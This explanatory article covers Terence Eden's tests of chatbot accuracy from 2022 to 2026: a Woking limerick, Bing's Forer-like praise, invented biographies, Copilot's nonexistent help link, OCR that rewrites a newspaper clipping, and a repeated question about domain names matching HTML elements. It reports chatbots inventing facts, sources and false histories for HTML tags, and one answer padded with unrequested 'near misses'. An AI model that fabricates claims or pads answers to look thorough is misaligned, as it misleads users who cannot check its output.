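# Terence Eden's tests of whether chatbots get facts right

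## Terence Eden and his first posts on chatbots, 2022 to 2023

Terence Eden is a British technologist who writes a long-running personal blog. Since December 2022 he has asked chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT questions with checkable answers and published what they got wrong. Most of the questions are small. One, which he asked in 2025 and again in September 2026, is based on a list he made in 2023 of internet domain endings that share a name with a building block of web pages. He argues from these tests that nobody should treat chatbots as a source of truth.

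Eden's field is open standards, the public specifications that let different computer systems exchange data. He left the mobile phone industry for the British Civil Service, where he worked on digital policy for central government and the health service. The Government Digital Service introduced him on its podcast in November 2018 as its open standards lead, and according to OpenUK's short profile *Terence Eden*, he also represented the UK government at the W3C, the body that sets standards for the web. He is not an AI researcher, but he knew something about the subject before ChatGPT appeared. He had taken a short machine learning course as part of a master's degree, briefly taught senior leaders about AI, and fed thousands of photographs of memorial benches to an image generator to see what it produced. He had also complained that Google's AI could not understand restaurant menus, with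 a picture of a chicken tikka masala priced at £1,990. People in the technology industry still read his blog, and the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted it in September 2026 on the number of new internet domains that scammers register.

### How a chatbot composes an answer

The part of a chatbot that writes the answers is a large language model (LLM), a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Given a question, the model computes a probability for every word that might come first in the reply. (Strictly it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The program picks one of the likelier candidates, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the reply ends. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

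P(answer) = P(word 1 | question) × P(word 2 | question, word 1) × P(word 3 | question, words 1 and 2) × …

The pick usually involves some chance, so the same question can get different answers on different occasions. Engineers call this non-determinism.

In February 2023, Eden suggested in *Demonstrating a LLM using children* (Eden, 2023) that a party game gives a fair picture of how an LLM produces text. The first player says "Once", the second "Once upon", the third "Once upon a", and each player after that repeats the story and adds a word. Everybody knows what to say up to "Once upon a time", but after that the choices vary. One player might add "there", another "I", and another "dragons", which the remaining players must then keep in the story. Eden invited players to notice which tropes recur, which early choices dominate the rest, and where the story goes if everyone has just watched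 a marathon of Disney princess films.

The game also shows why a fluent answer can be false. A player needs a feel for how stories go but doesn't need to know anything about dragons. Likewise, no term in the product above measures truth. A true sentence scores well when it or similar sentences appear often enough in the training text, but a false sentence also scores well when it closely resembles true ones. When a model produces a false statement, quotation or source as if it were fact, this is usually called a hallucination. Developers train chatbots further after this first stage, and many chatbots can now search the web before answering. Both steps change how often errors occur, but the model still writes its reply one token at a time.

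Eden said the comparison was imperfect because each player in the game has a different mind and has read different things, whereas ChatGPT runs on one model, and because some players try to wreck the story on purpose. A reader commented on the post that the two might be more alike than Eden allowed, because the training text comes from millions of people and the model may keep all their competing habits. Eden called the new chatbots "Automatic Improvisers".

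### A limerick about Woking

Eden ran his first test in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. In *OpenAI and the limits of mechanical poetry* (Eden, 2022), he asked it for a limerick about a man from Woking, a town in Surrey. In a limerick, the first, second and fifth lines rhyme, and the third rhymes with the fourth. ChatGPT's five lines ended in "Woking", "uneventful", "bank", "tank" and "adventurous", so only the third and fourth rhymed. In a note below the verse, ChatGPT said that Woking is known for a tank factory dating from the early twentieth century, but the town has no tank factory.

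The factory seems to have come from the word game. The text needed a rhyme for "bank", and "tank" was a good one. Once "tank" was in the text, a note explaining what a tank was doing in Woking became a likely continuation, and a factory is as plausible an explanation as any. This is a guess, because the output alone can't show what caused it, but it fits both the procedure and Eden's amusement that the program had felt obliged to explain its joke.

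Eden then asked for a limerick in the style of Edward Lear, the Victorian writer of nonsense verse, and got one about an owl named Boo that rhymed throughout. He thought it good enough to check whether Lear had written it. It also came with a note, which dated Lear's *A Book of Nonsense* to 1846 and which Eden found entirely accurate. A reader who knew neither Woking nor Lear could not have told which of the two notes was accurate.

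When Eden combined the two requests and asked for a limerick in the style of Lear about a man from Woking, ChatGPT produced five lines with the right metre and rhymes in the right places. The only remaining faults were in how the rhymes sounded. It rhymed "clever" with "better" and, in another attempt, "Shakespeare" with "treasure" and "pleasure". Eden inferred that the model had linked words spelled with "re" at the end. That seems right, since it had learned from written text and not from speech.

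ChatGPT could write a limerick all along, but the plain request didn't produce one and the request that mentioned Lear did. This affects how one reads the later tests, because a wrong answer to one wording of a question is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability to answer it. It does show that a user can get a wrong answer, which is worth knowing.

Eden placed all this in a long history of mechanical verse, from a 1677 pamphlet on composing Latin lines by rule to John Clarke's "Eureka Machine" of 1845, which produced them on command. He also distinguished between whether a poem rhymes or scans, which anyone can check, and whether it moves the reader, which is much harder to assess. He kept to this distinction in his later tests.

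### What error rate is acceptable

Later the same month, Eden (2022) turned to errors in general in *What's an acceptable number of failures?* He wrote that the one question he had urged his class of senior leaders to consider was what failure rate they could accept. To answer it, they needed to distinguish false positives from false negatives. In a cancer test, a false positive wrongly indicates cancer, and a false negative misses it. A false positive can lead to needless treatment and distress, while a false negative can harm the patient and lead to a lawsuit for negligence.

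A test can avoid all false positives by always coming back negative, or all false negatives by always coming back positive. But reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other, so somebody has to decide which is worse. Blackstone's ratio, a long-standing maxim in English law, holds that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. The choice is harder to avoid at scale. A person who sorts ten emails a day can get every one right, but nobody sorts a million without mistakes, and a social network that insists on catching every abusive message will block many innocent ones. Eden thought people should accept this, since both kinds of error "can only ever be reduced". One reader suggested a partial solution for cancer screening, in which a cheap first filter that misses very little is followed by a slower, more careful check, perhaps by a doctor.

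Eden was writing here about spam filters and content moderation, not chatbots, but the same reasoning applies to chatbots. A chatbot that replied "I don't know" to everything would never hallucinate but would be useless, so its makers have to choose how readily it answers when the evidence is thin. How many wrong answers a user can tolerate depends on the use, since a bad rhyme is harmless but a wrong drug dose could kill someone.

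Eden wrote in the post that the most painful thing about moderation is that users see the mistakes but can't judge how many decisions were right. His own later method of publishing chatbots' failures has a similar problem, because readers learn that the failures happen but can't work out how often.

### The Forer effect and Bing's opinion of a journalist

In February 2023 the journalist Martin Bryant posted what the new chatbot in Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had produced when asked about him. Eden (2023), in *How much of AI's recent success is due to the Forer Effect?*, used it to make a point about readers. (The post was out by 26 February, when the web developer Baldur Bjarnason (2023), in *How much of AI’s recent success is due to the Forer Effect?*, a short note under the same title, called the connection "obvious in hindsight".)

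The Forer effect is the tendency to accept a vague description as an accurate account of oneself. It is named after the psychologist Bertram Forer, who in 1949 reported an experiment on his introductory psychology class. *Barnum’s Ghost Gives an Encore Performance* (2013) recounts that Forer gave every student the same generalised assessment as though it were the result of a personality test, and the students agreed that he had grasped their characters. The assessment used 13 statements. Critics of such tests later named the tendency the Barnum effect, after the showman, to shame psychologists whose reports fitted their patients only because the reports were trivial. Eden's favourite statement of this kind is "Some of your aspirations tend to be pretty unrealistic."

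Bing's text about Bryant had two paragraphs, the first admiring and the second mildly critical. Eden thought the first was a reasonably good summary of Bryant's online presence. He asked his readers to reread the second as if it were about them. Asking what could show each phrase to be false is a useful way to sort them.

| Phrase in Bing's text | What could show it false |
|---|---|
| "knowledgeable and influential figure in the tech and media industry" | The industry is a matter of fact; the adjectives are praise |
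| "a lot of experience and expertise in his field" | Very little; it fits any established professional |
| "shares his insights and opinions with his audience" | Very little; journalists do this for a living |
| "passionate about innovation, entrepreneurship, and consumer rights" | His published articles, above all on consumer rights |
| "tweeted about aliens invading Earth" | His Twitter account |
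| "I don't agree with everything he says or does" | Nothing |
| "sometimes makes assumptions or generalizations" | Nothing; "sometimes" covers everyone |
| "could be more open-minded and respectful" | Nothing |

On this reading, Eden judged the first paragraph too leniently. Apart from compliments, it mentions only an industry, three interests and one tweet. The tweet is the only claim about a particular event, so it is the best test of whether Bing had found out anything about Bryant. Eden did not report whether Bryant had sent it.

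Eden's broad conclusion was that much of ChatGPT's appeal lay in sentences that mean little until readers supply the meaning, as they do at a psychic's cold reading. The Forer effect explains why a person might feel understood after reading Bing's second paragraph, but not why the date of Lear's book was correct, or the statement about the tank factory, which was neither vague nor flattering. Specific statements like these have to be checked by someone who knows the facts.

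### ChatGPT's biographies of two bloggers

Two other bloggers made that check on early versions of ChatGPT, each on the subject they knew best. In *AI is lying to you*, Dan Q (2023) asked in April 2023 about the blogger behind Dan Q's own website and sorted the errors in the reply into three categories. Phrases about gaming and an active social media presence were exaggerations. The more serious "believable lies" were that Dan Q had created the web puzzle *Notpron*, had contributed to Linux and the Mozilla browser, and had worked for the software company Canonical. The third category, which had a ruder label, covered claims about a job at Google and frequent posts on Twitter. A well-known collection of training text included Dan Q's website, so the errors probably weren't caused by a lack of material.

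A follow-up question made things worse. According to Dan Q, ChatGPT would have named the real author of *Notpron* if asked at the start, but once the false claim was in the conversation, it produced more text supporting it. Dan Q called this lying, a term taken from Willison's *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them*. *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them* concedes that a model has no intentions, but defends the word as a warning that people will understand. Dan Q advised using such a tool only for work that users could do, and therefore check, themselves.

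In *This is who ChatGPT thinks I am*, Gareth Saunders checked each claim in a biography ChatGPT wrote of him and counted 9 correct facts and 12 incorrect ones. The biography correctly described him as a writer, a podcaster and a priest in the Scottish Episcopal Church. It also falsely credited him with a doctorate in theology from Durham, a lectureship, programmes on BBC Radio Scotland and two books. The count of 9 is a little generous, because two of the correct facts only repeat what Saunders had said in his question, that he used to work at the University of St Andrews.

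The false claims in both biographies are true of other, similar people. Some web developers work at Google, and some scholarly priests hold theology doctorates. An outsider would have caught stranger claims more easily.

Newer models do better on this kind of question, though unevenly. *What six AI models do and don't know about me* (Bownds, 2026) reports how several chatbots answered one plain question about its author, the retired biologist Deric Bownds, in June 2026. Bownds wrote up the results with help from one of the chatbots, Anthropic's Claude. Every chatbot got the outline of Bownds's career right, but about a third of the biography from the Chinese model DeepSeek was invented, including a whole book with a title, a thesis and a publication date. ChatGPT correctly gave a birth date, a birthplace, Harvard degrees and a departmental chairmanship. Perplexity, a chatbot built around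 web search, hedged nearly everything and gave the least information, which put it at the cautious end of the trade-off that Eden had taught to his senior leaders. Bownds credits ChatGPT's details to deep recall from training, but they may have come from a web search. Bownds ran some of the chatbots in private browser sessions to discourage searches, and a private session does not by itself prevent them.

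People with a smaller public record are a harder case. In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) audited eight models and found that GPT-4o, by then an old model, could produce 11 kinds of personal detail about everyday users with at least 60% accuracy. A name alone often indicates a person's sex and likely first language, so this accuracy doesn't necessarily mean the model had stored anything about the individual.

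Bownds had begun with a rule of thumb for spotting inventions, which was to distrust any claim that is highly specific, appears in only one chatbot's answer and comes without hedging. But ChatGPT's correct details fitted that description, and so did the book DeepSeek made up. Agreement between chatbots was no more reliable, since two of them gave the same retirement year after consulting the same web pages. The year happened to be right, but Bownds had to confirm it. A stranger reading the same answers could easily fall into what Eden's later posts call Gell-Mann amnesia, which is noticing a source's errors on familiar subjects and still trusting it on the rest.

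## Invented documentation, miscounted letters and a misread newspaper, late 2024 to mid 2025

### Copilot's missing help page

GitHub is a Microsoft-owned website where programmers store code and work on it together. By October 2024 it had put a button for Copilot, its AI assistant, on every page. Eden's first question to Copilot was whether he could turn it off. According to Eden (2024), in *GitHub's Copilot lies about its own documentation*, Copilot replied with a link to a page named "disabling GitHub Copilot" in the getting-started section of GitHub's official documentation. He followed the link and got a 404 error, which means the server had nothing at that address.

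The false part was the address, which began with the right site and followed the usual pattern of GitHub's help pages, as one would expect from a model that generates addresses piece by piece like any other text. Eden wrote that the page was made up. The 404 error doesn't quite prove that, since GitHub could have moved or deleted the page, but the link was useless to him either way.

It is harder to say whether the setting existed, because switching Copilot off could mean several things. *Masking GitHub Copilot* (2024), a blog post from the same month, quoted GitHub's rule that students, teachers and open-source maintainers with a free subscription could not cancel it, and recommended hiding the buttons instead. That December, in a GitHub forum thread called *How do I disable Copilot?*, a staff member directed users to a setting that was supposed to hide Copilot across the site, but some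 replied that it was stuck on "Enabled". In *Disabling Copilot on GitHub* (January 2025), the developer Seth Larson called a way to remove the prompt from the home page the first GitHub feature worth enjoying in months.

GitHub eventually published a page on disabling the free version of Copilot, at a different address from the one Eden received. The page describes a "Show Copilot" setting, which one user, heidi-holappa, could not find, according to *Documentation on fully disabling Co-pilot in Github is deprecated*. *Disabling GitHub Copilot in 6 simple steps and 6 weeks waiting* (2026) describes a developer still having to ask GitHub's support staff repeatedly in June 2026. The correct answer to Eden's question in October 2024 was therefore probably "not completely". Most software has a help page on switching features off, so a reply linking to one was more likely than a reply that GitHub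 had no such page.

Eden called this a "basic functionality test", because he was asking only for accurate information about the product. It is fair to expect that of GitHub, but the test is a weaker measure of the model. The model cannot see its own settings, and its information about Copilot comes only from the text it was trained on, which may not have covered the new button. GitHub could have had the program search the current help pages before answering.

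After this, Eden asked why he should trust Copilot with his code. One reader replied that it had helped move a project to a newer version of .NET, Microsoft's programming framework. The reader pasted each error message back into the chat until the project worked, which took tens of minutes instead of days. A wrong answer usually led to another error message, so the reader rarely had to trust Copilot.

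### The letter i in "teamwork"

Google's search engine now places an AI Overview, a summary written by its Gemini model, above many of its results. In June 2025 Eden typed in "How many i's in teamwork?" and Google replied that the word, which has no i's, contained one.

Eden (2025), in *Large Language Models and Pareidolia*, attributed the mistake to the saying that there is no "I" in "team". Dozens of business writers have argued that there is one, and he thought their articles had skewed the model's statistics. Another explanation is that models receive text as tokens, so "teamwork" arrives as one or two units rather than eight letters, and the model has to recall the spelling. The wording of the question also suggests that there is something to count. Asking about "framework", which also has no i but isn't linked to a proverb, would help separate these explanations. Eden reported only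 the one question.

In his second example, Google and Meta were both telling people that Cape Breton Island runs 12 minutes ahead of mainland Nova Scotia. Janel Comeau, who writes for the Canadian satirical site *The Beaverton*, had made this up for an article in 2024 and later noticed the two companies repeating it. Eden grouped the two errors together because language models "do not understand satire", but the errors probably arose differently. No serious source puts an i in "teamwork", whereas the systems accurately repeated the time zone claim from a published article.

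He used both to illustrate pareidolia, the tendency to see familiar patterns, especially faces, where there are none. People see faces in clouds because the brain is very ready to recognise them, and a few false alarms are a small price for that. Software makes similar mistakes. Eden's photo program, which was looking for friends to tag, offered him a painting of Ada Lovelace and a bust of Charles Babbage. A language model's pareidolia, he argued, is to accept text as correct because its grammar and phrasing are right, even when its content is rubbish. (The philosopher Luciano Floridi has used the word for nearly the opposite error. His "semantic pareidolia", as Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Pareidolia* explains, is the human habit of seeing a conscious mind in a program that converses.)

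The comparison describes well how fluent falsehoods arise. But Eden also concluded that no adjustment of parameters or prompts could fix the problem, and two examples from one cheap, fast service can't support that conclusion. A reader replied that the strongest models often reject clearly false statements in the text they receive, and blamed the cheap model that Google used for AI Overviews. Another reader later asked Google the teamwork question again and still got a wrong answer.

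Eden compared chatbots to an intern who was top of the class at the best university but whitens the boss's tea with correction fluid. One such mistake makes the boss doubt everything else the intern does. That doubt is usually justified with people, because someone who puts correction fluid in tea probably lacks common sense in general. Models' abilities are much more uneven, so failure at spelling is a poor guide to how well a model will, say, update a .NET project.

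### A friend at Google

Around the same time, Eden complained about AI Overviews to a friend with a fairly senior job on Gemini. Eden said that every one he saw was wrong, sometimes obviously and sometimes subtly. The friend replied that he found them helpful and used them all the time to look up technical terms and hardware specifications. Eden sent him screenshots of recent failures, and the friend wrote back, "Interesting. We are seeing the opposite."

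Eden (2025) wrote about this puzzle in *Why do people have such dramatically different experiences using AI?* Neither man had kept count, so "every time" and "all the time" are impressions. The two were also probably asking different things. Many web pages repeat a processor's specifications in nearly the same words, so they are about the easiest material to summarize. The friend may also have missed errors that Eden would have caught, and an annoyed user remembers failures better than successes. Both men could have been describing their own searches accurately.

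### The Halloween clipping

At the friend's suggestion, Eden then asked Gemini to extract the text from a scan of an old newspaper article, a task called optical character recognition (OCR). The article was about Halloween at Chipping Hill Infants School in Witham, Essex. The scan had decent resolution, and the text was in English and set in columns. Eden could check the whole result because he had the correct text in front of him.

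Gemini's version began with the school's name spelled correctly, then stopped matching the printed text. A reader later copied the printed words with an iPhone's text recognition, so the two versions can be compared.

| Printed, from the reader's phone | Gemini |
|---|---|
| "enjoying stretching their imaginations" | "engaged in trying out all sorts of imaginations" |
| "when who knows what strange spirits will be abroad?" | "And god knows what strange spirits will be abroad." |

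In the second row, Gemini also put its sentence inside quotation marks, which turned the reporter's playful question into a remark by an unnamed person. In the first row, the printed word "enjoying" breaks across two lines after "en-". Gemini reproduced the break in the right place but continued with "gaged". It seems to have read the first two letters from the page and filled in the rest of the phrase with words that fit what schoolchildren usually do, though the output alone can't confirm this.

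Further down, the article described a six-year-old called Joanne Kirby. Gemini wrote that she would be staying up to watch on 31 October and had made a paper witch. ChatGPT, given the same text, wrote that she promised to be "a scary little witch" on the night. Eden found that both had invented sentences. The two versions differ so much that a reader could tell at least one was wrong without checking the newspaper.

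Eden counted half a dozen mistakes in an article of about 300 words. Several were whole phrases, so accuracy was lower than the 98% that one wrong word per mistake would give, and some attributed words to a child that the child hadn't said. Eden thought he could have typed the article with fewer errors and had probably spent more time on corrections than he saved. He reported that Tesseract, a free OCR program much older than the chatbots, did far better, though he gave no error count for it. He said it might mistake a speck of dust for a comma but had "never invented new sentences".

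### Why Tesseract garbles and a language model rewrites

A traditional OCR program works along each line of print and decides which character the marks most resemble. If the ink is smudged it may output "c" for "e", and then it moves on to the next mark. The length of its output depends on the length of the line, so it has little room for an extra clause. A language model that accepts images writes its transcription the way it writes everything else, one token at a time, with the picture as an additional input:

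P(next word | image, words already written)

A model transcribing clear print should rely on the image. If the print is blurred, or the model gives the image too little weight, it tends to choose whatever usually follows the words already written. *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026) tested DeepSeek-OCR on a sentence about issues of the *Speaker*, with the name changed to "Squeaker" in legible type. The model transcribed the name as "Square" and, in the same sentence, turned "rebound" into "rebroadcast". The paper describes this as putting linguistic probability ahead of visual evidence.

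Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, measured how common this is. They took 1,455 single-page documents in English, Chinese and Korean, altered about 5% of the characters, and rendered the pages cleanly, so that a faithful transcription would keep every alteration. In one condition, they shuffled the inner letters of some words, turning "standard" into "sdanartd", and counted how often each system restored the original. On the English pages, Tesseract never restored a scrambled word, while the language model Qwen3.5-4B restored 27% of them and olmOCR-2-7B restored 59%. Errors also increased in the words that had not been altered, where one model made over seven times as many as it had on the unaltered page.

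Google's models did much better. Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the generation available around the time of Eden's test, restored 1.65% of the scrambled words, and the newer Gemini 3 Flash restored none. This suggests that language models don't inevitably rewrite the text they read. The results don't rule out Gemini inventing text from poor scans, because Lee and colleagues used sharp pages and an old newspaper may not be as clear.

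Historical documents provide a closer comparison. In *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), Gardella, Mariño and colleagues ran 18 systems and settings on 175 pages from the archives of Uruguay's military dictatorship, most of them typewritten and all scanned from microfilm. On the median page, Tesseract got 11.9% of characters wrong and the best language model 1.7%, the reverse of Eden's experience. But the models also added names to lists of people and replaced one person or country with another, mostly where the typing was clearly legible. The prompt told them to mark unreadable passages as illegible, but most of them wrote plausible Spanish instead. *CHURRO* (2025), a study of historical documents in many languages, describes a model that could not read an eighteenth-century Dutch letter and transcribed it as "This is a letter", in Dutch. Some models in the study also struggled with multi-column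 pages like Eden's newspaper.

Gardella and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of error by what is on the page. Reading "e" as "c" on a damaged page is a recognition error. A word that fits the context but has no support in the image is a hallucination. Recognition errors usually produce non-words, which a spellchecker or proofreader will notice, while hallucinations read like normal prose. *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026), a study of Ancient Greek and Arabic books, found that language models' wrong words were more often real words than those of traditional programs. Nothing in "engaged in trying out" would make a reader suspicious, so the only way to catch the error is to compare the transcript with the scan line by line, and then the machine has saved very little work. An archive that wants to search millions of pages might still prefer the model with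 fewer errors overall, but a historian quoting a witness would be safer with Tesseract, because its typos are easier to spot.

### The readers' repeats

Eden's post drew dozens of replies, and several readers had tried the clipping themselves. One got perfect transcriptions from Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini on the first attempt, and was surprised that Gemini managed it. Another gave Gemini both images in the post and reported that it was completely accurate. The reader with the iPhone had also tried Claude Sonnet 4 and concluded that people were getting different results. One reply compared most arguments about AI to a bug report from a user who won't say which version of the software they are running.

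Simon Willison, who had been experimenting with such models for a year, was surprised too, and asked how large the image was and exactly which model Eden had used. Willison's own worst result had come from a very long image, which the service had shrunk until the text was illegible, and the model had made up the whole answer. Eden replied that the full scan was about 2,400 pixels wide for six columns, but he didn't name the model. That width allows 400 pixels per column, or roughly 15 for each character in a line of 26, which is enough to read comfortably. Nobody established whether the service had shrunk Eden's image, but if it had halved the width, the model would have had only seven or eight pixels per character and would have guessed much more often.

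Willison added that he had trusted even the best models with documents this complex for only about four months. If so, someone who last tried the task at the start of 2025, or who used a cheaper model, could reasonably have agreed with Eden. Willison had also seen a 6-gigabyte version of one model produce garbage on a task that someone else's 9-gigabyte version handled much better.

The accurate transcriptions show that these chatbots could read the images in the post, so Eden's result doesn't establish what they can do in general. But the transcriptions don't show that the failure he saw was a fluke. At least some of the readers used the short extracts on his blog, which are easier to transcribe than a wide page of columns, and they may have used different models. They could also have been lucky. If Gemini made errors in one transcription in three, two readers would still both get accurate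 copies four times out of nine. Running Eden's original file through one named model twenty times would have given a rough failure rate, but nobody who replied reported doing this.

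## One question asked in 2025 and again in 2026

Eden's next test is a one-line question whose answer anyone can check. In September 2025 he asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, "Which TLDs have the same name as valid HTML5 elements?" He reported in *LLMs are still surprisingly bad at some simple tasks* that all three got it wrong. Some critics said the models would be better in a year, so he tried again in September 2026 and published the answers in *Are LLMs still surprisingly bad at some simple tasks?* (Eden, 2026). This time the answers ranged from a long, mostly wrong list to two lists that he accepted as complete.

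### The two lists

A top-level domain (TLD) is the last part of an internet address, such as .com. Two-letter domains such as .br belong to countries and territories. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) keeps the register of TLDs, which IANA's *Root Zone Management* describes as the authoritative record. According to Wikipedia's *List of Internet top-level domains*, the register had 1,593 entries in February 2026. Of these, 167 were retired, revoked or only for testing, so a little over 1,400 were live.

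HTML is the language of web pages, and an HTML element is one of its named building blocks. The audio element puts a sound player on the page, br breaks a line, and code marks text as computer code. HTML has somewhat more than a hundred elements. (Strictly, HTML5 is the version that the W3C finished in 2014, but people often use the name for modern HTML in general, as Eden does.)

To answer the question, one checks whether each HTML element has a domain with exactly the same spelling. The audio element matches .audio, and br matches .br, Brazil's domain. The code element has no match because only .codes exists. Nav, the element for a block of navigation links, has no match either, and the closest domain is .navy. The domain .app exists, but HTML has no app element. A chatbot can therefore go wrong by inventing a domain, inventing an element, or leaving out a match.

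Eden knew the answer because he had worked it out by hand in September 2023. In *False Friends*, he listed the 15 current HTML elements that share a name with a top-level domain, which are audio, br, data, hr, li, link, map, menu, search, select, style, td, th, tr and video. He listed center and tt separately because they are no longer valid HTML. Six of the 15 are country codes, including td (Chad), th (Thailand) and tr (Turkey), which in HTML mark a table's cells, header cells and rows. His list was correct. All 17 domains are active in IANA's register, *Top-Level Domains*, and no other standard element shares a name with a domain there.

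Before he compared the lists, Eden had asked ChatGPT the question in exactly the words he used later, so the 2025 test was already a repeat, at least for ChatGPT. In the earlier test, ChatGPT answered .dev and .app. Both are real domains, but neither is an element, so both answers were wrong.

### The answers in September 2025

ChatGPT listed six names under the heading "Confirmed Matches": audio, code, link, menu, nav and video. Eden objected that it had missed several and that .code does not exist. He did not object to .nav in the post, but he told a reader in the comments that it doesn't exist either. ChatGPT had found 4 of the 15.

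Gemini began with address, article, aside, audio and body, defined each, and continued for another dozen names, which Eden left out. It seems to have recited HTML elements in alphabetical order without checking whether any were domains. Eden wrote that the list had no overlap with the real domains, but .audio is one.

Claude did best, with seven correct names and no false ones. It then listed .app and .art as "potential matches", with a note that neither was a standard element. Eden considered this padding. He also wrote that Claude had ignored a dozen more correct answers, but his own list has only eight more, or ten with the obsolete pair. Claude missed every country code but only two of the nine other names, map and search.

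These marking errors don't change the verdicts, since all three answers were incomplete, but they show how hard such lists are to check by eye, even for the person who compiled the answer. A reader then posted a better list of 14 names from Gemini 2.5 Pro in its "thinking" mode, in which a model writes out intermediate reasoning before it replies. Eden answered that the list lacked br and search and had made up .nav. He was right about those three errors but didn't mention four others. The list also lacked data and li, and it included form, which has no domain, and date, which is not an element. The reader or the model may have written "date" for "data".

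### The retest

Eden published the second round on 22 September 2026. He ran Gemini himself, and friends and acquaintances supplied some of the other answers.

Gemini's default "Flash" model listed .a, .app, .art, .audio and .bar, followed by a dozen more. No top-level domain has only one letter, so .a can't exist. The other four domains are real, but HTML has never had an app, art or bar element. Gemini described app as a deprecated tag and bar as one from an old draft. Its visible mistakes in 2025 had been invented domains, but most were now invented elements, each with a short false history that a reader would have to look up to disprove.

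The same company's extended-thinking model made nothing up but missed `data`, `map`, `search` and `select`. If Eden noted every omission, the model found 11 of the 15 correct answers.

A friend ran the question on Claude, which missed "search" and "select" and again gave no country codes. Eden said it would be a weak defence to argue that country codes fall outside the question. He was right, since IANA lists them in the same register as the other names and labels them as a type of top-level domain. Claude found seven of the other nine names, the same number as a year earlier, but this time it included "map" and missed "select".

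Another friend used a different Claude model, whose matches looked accurate to Eden. It added eight "near misses that don't count": .codes, .forum, .pictures, .market, .navy, .press, .dell and .baseball. All eight domains exist. Eden could see why .codes and .pictures were included but not the rest, and he thought they were there to make the answer look well researched. A simpler explanation is that seven of them begin with the name of an HTML element (code, picture, mark, nav, pre, del and base), and .forum is one letter away from form. Nobody had asked for near misses, and Claude should have explained the pattern, but the list was coherent.

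Perplexity reported 54 matches. At most 17 could have been right, even counting obsolete names, so at least 37 were wrong. Someone also ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at a very high effort setting, and its answer seemed to contain every element and identified two as obsolete.

The other complete answer came from Siri, Apple's voice assistant, which had copied it from Eden's own website. It listed the right names with nothing added, and Eden was astonished until he saw that the link underneath led to his site.

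| System | Correct, out of 15 | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2023 | 0 | Invented the elements dev and app |
| ChatGPT, 2025 | 4 | Invented .code and .nav; missed 11 |
| Gemini, 2025 | At least 1 | Four of the five names Eden printed |
| Claude, 2025 | 7 | Missed map, search and all six country codes |
| Gemini Flash, 2026 | At least 1 | Four of the five names Eden printed |
| Gemini, extended thinking, 2026 | 11 | Missed data, map, search and select |
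| Claude, first run, 2026 | 7 | Missed search, select and all six country codes |
| Claude, second run, 2026 | Looked accurate to Eden | Eight unexplained near misses |
| Perplexity, 2026 | Not reported | At least 37 of 54 |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Apparently all | None that Eden found |
| Siri, 2026 | All | None; copied from Eden's page |

The best answers improved a great deal in a year, but the default Gemini model was about as bad as before. Newer models soon followed. By 28 September, Willison's *2026 in LLMs (so far)* (2026) covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and two months later Willison's *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (2026) covered Gemini 4 Neon.

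### Whether Eden asked badly

Eden expected the objection that he had prompted the models badly, and he answered it in the first comment on his 2025 post. He wrote that the question was factual and not particularly ambiguous. He also asked how much prompting it would take to get a correct answer, and whether that would be more work than doing the job by hand.

A reader replied that Eden had indeed prompted the model wrong, and described a three-step method. The reader first told the model to print all the top-level domains. It responded with a link or a message that the list was too long, but printed the list when the reader insisted. Once the two lists were in separate tables, the reader explained how to build a third from them, and reported that this worked. The third table held ten names, all correct: audio, br, hr, li, link, style, td, th, tr and video. That is an improvement on ChatGPT's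 four, but the reader had not noticed that data, map, menu, search and select were missing. Either the model's lists were incomplete or it skipped lines when it compared them.

Another reader suggested, plausibly, that language models are bad at working methodically through more than a few dozen items. A model answering from memory, without the two lists to compare, has to produce element names one by one and recall whether each is also a domain. It can mistake a familiar name like nav for a domain because so many short English words are domains. The thinking modes probably do better because they let the model go through the candidates before answering.

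A third reader argued that chatbots are reliable on subjects that many texts cover, such as how betting odds work, and unreliable on novel questions like Eden's. Eden answered that both lists were well documented and that his own answer had been online for two years. The reader replied that one blog post isn't enough documentation. The reader's argument was the stronger one for a model working from memory, because plenty of pages give one list or the other and hardly any compare them. But a single page was enough for a system that searches the web, as Siri's answer showed a year later.

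The best method is to have a program do the comparison. A few lines of code can load the two lists, check every name and print those that appear in both. Eden suggested such a script in the 2026 post, as something he would expect of a bright teenager. Many chatbots can now write and run one, and a user can ask for it in a sentence. So the right prompt may take much less effort than Eden implied, but only for someone who already knows that the plain question is risky. In 2026 Eden was concerned about everybody else. He wrote that people will accept an answer if it is "answer-shaped", and that nobody would suspect the computer of a mistake on a dull task.

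Much of the disagreement arises because Eden was testing what an ordinary person gets from the default settings, while his critics wanted to know what a model can do when a skilled person uses it. Asking the default model a plain question is the right test for Eden's purpose, but, as with the Woking limerick, a wrong answer is weak evidence of what the model can do.

### How much one question can show

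The test is easy to check because the answer is short and can be compared with two public lists. Eden published the exact wording, so anyone can use the same question to track models over several years. He also linked to several of the 2026 conversations, so readers can check his account of them.

The weakness, as with the newspaper clipping, is that Eden reported only one answer from each model. After the retest he asked how confident anyone could be that a "non-determinist computer" would always give the right answer, and a single answer is little evidence of that. By the usual 5% standard, one correct answer rules out only success rates below 5%, and one wrong answer rules out only those above 95%. Ten correct answers in ten tries would rule out success rates below about 74%, because a model that is right with probability *p* gets all ten right with probability *p*¹⁰, which is less than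 5% when *p* is below about 74%.

The comparison between the years is also imprecise. Eden didn't give version numbers for the three chatbots of 2025 or the two Claude models of 2026. In the second round, friends ran some of the models, perhaps with different settings, and people are more likely to send in striking answers. It's also unclear in some cases whether the model could search the web or run a program, which greatly affects performance on this task.

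Eden's list has been public since 2023, and the 2025 post drew thousands of views, so a system can now answer the question by finding his page, as Siri did. This is a good way to help a user, but it tests search, and the answer is only as reliable as the page. Siri happened to find a careful one, whereas Google and Meta had repeated an invented time zone from a satirical article. GPT-6 Astra may have found Eden's page too, as it flagged the same number of obsolete elements. Two new lists with no published comparison would better test whether models can compare them on their own.

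### The custom-element twist

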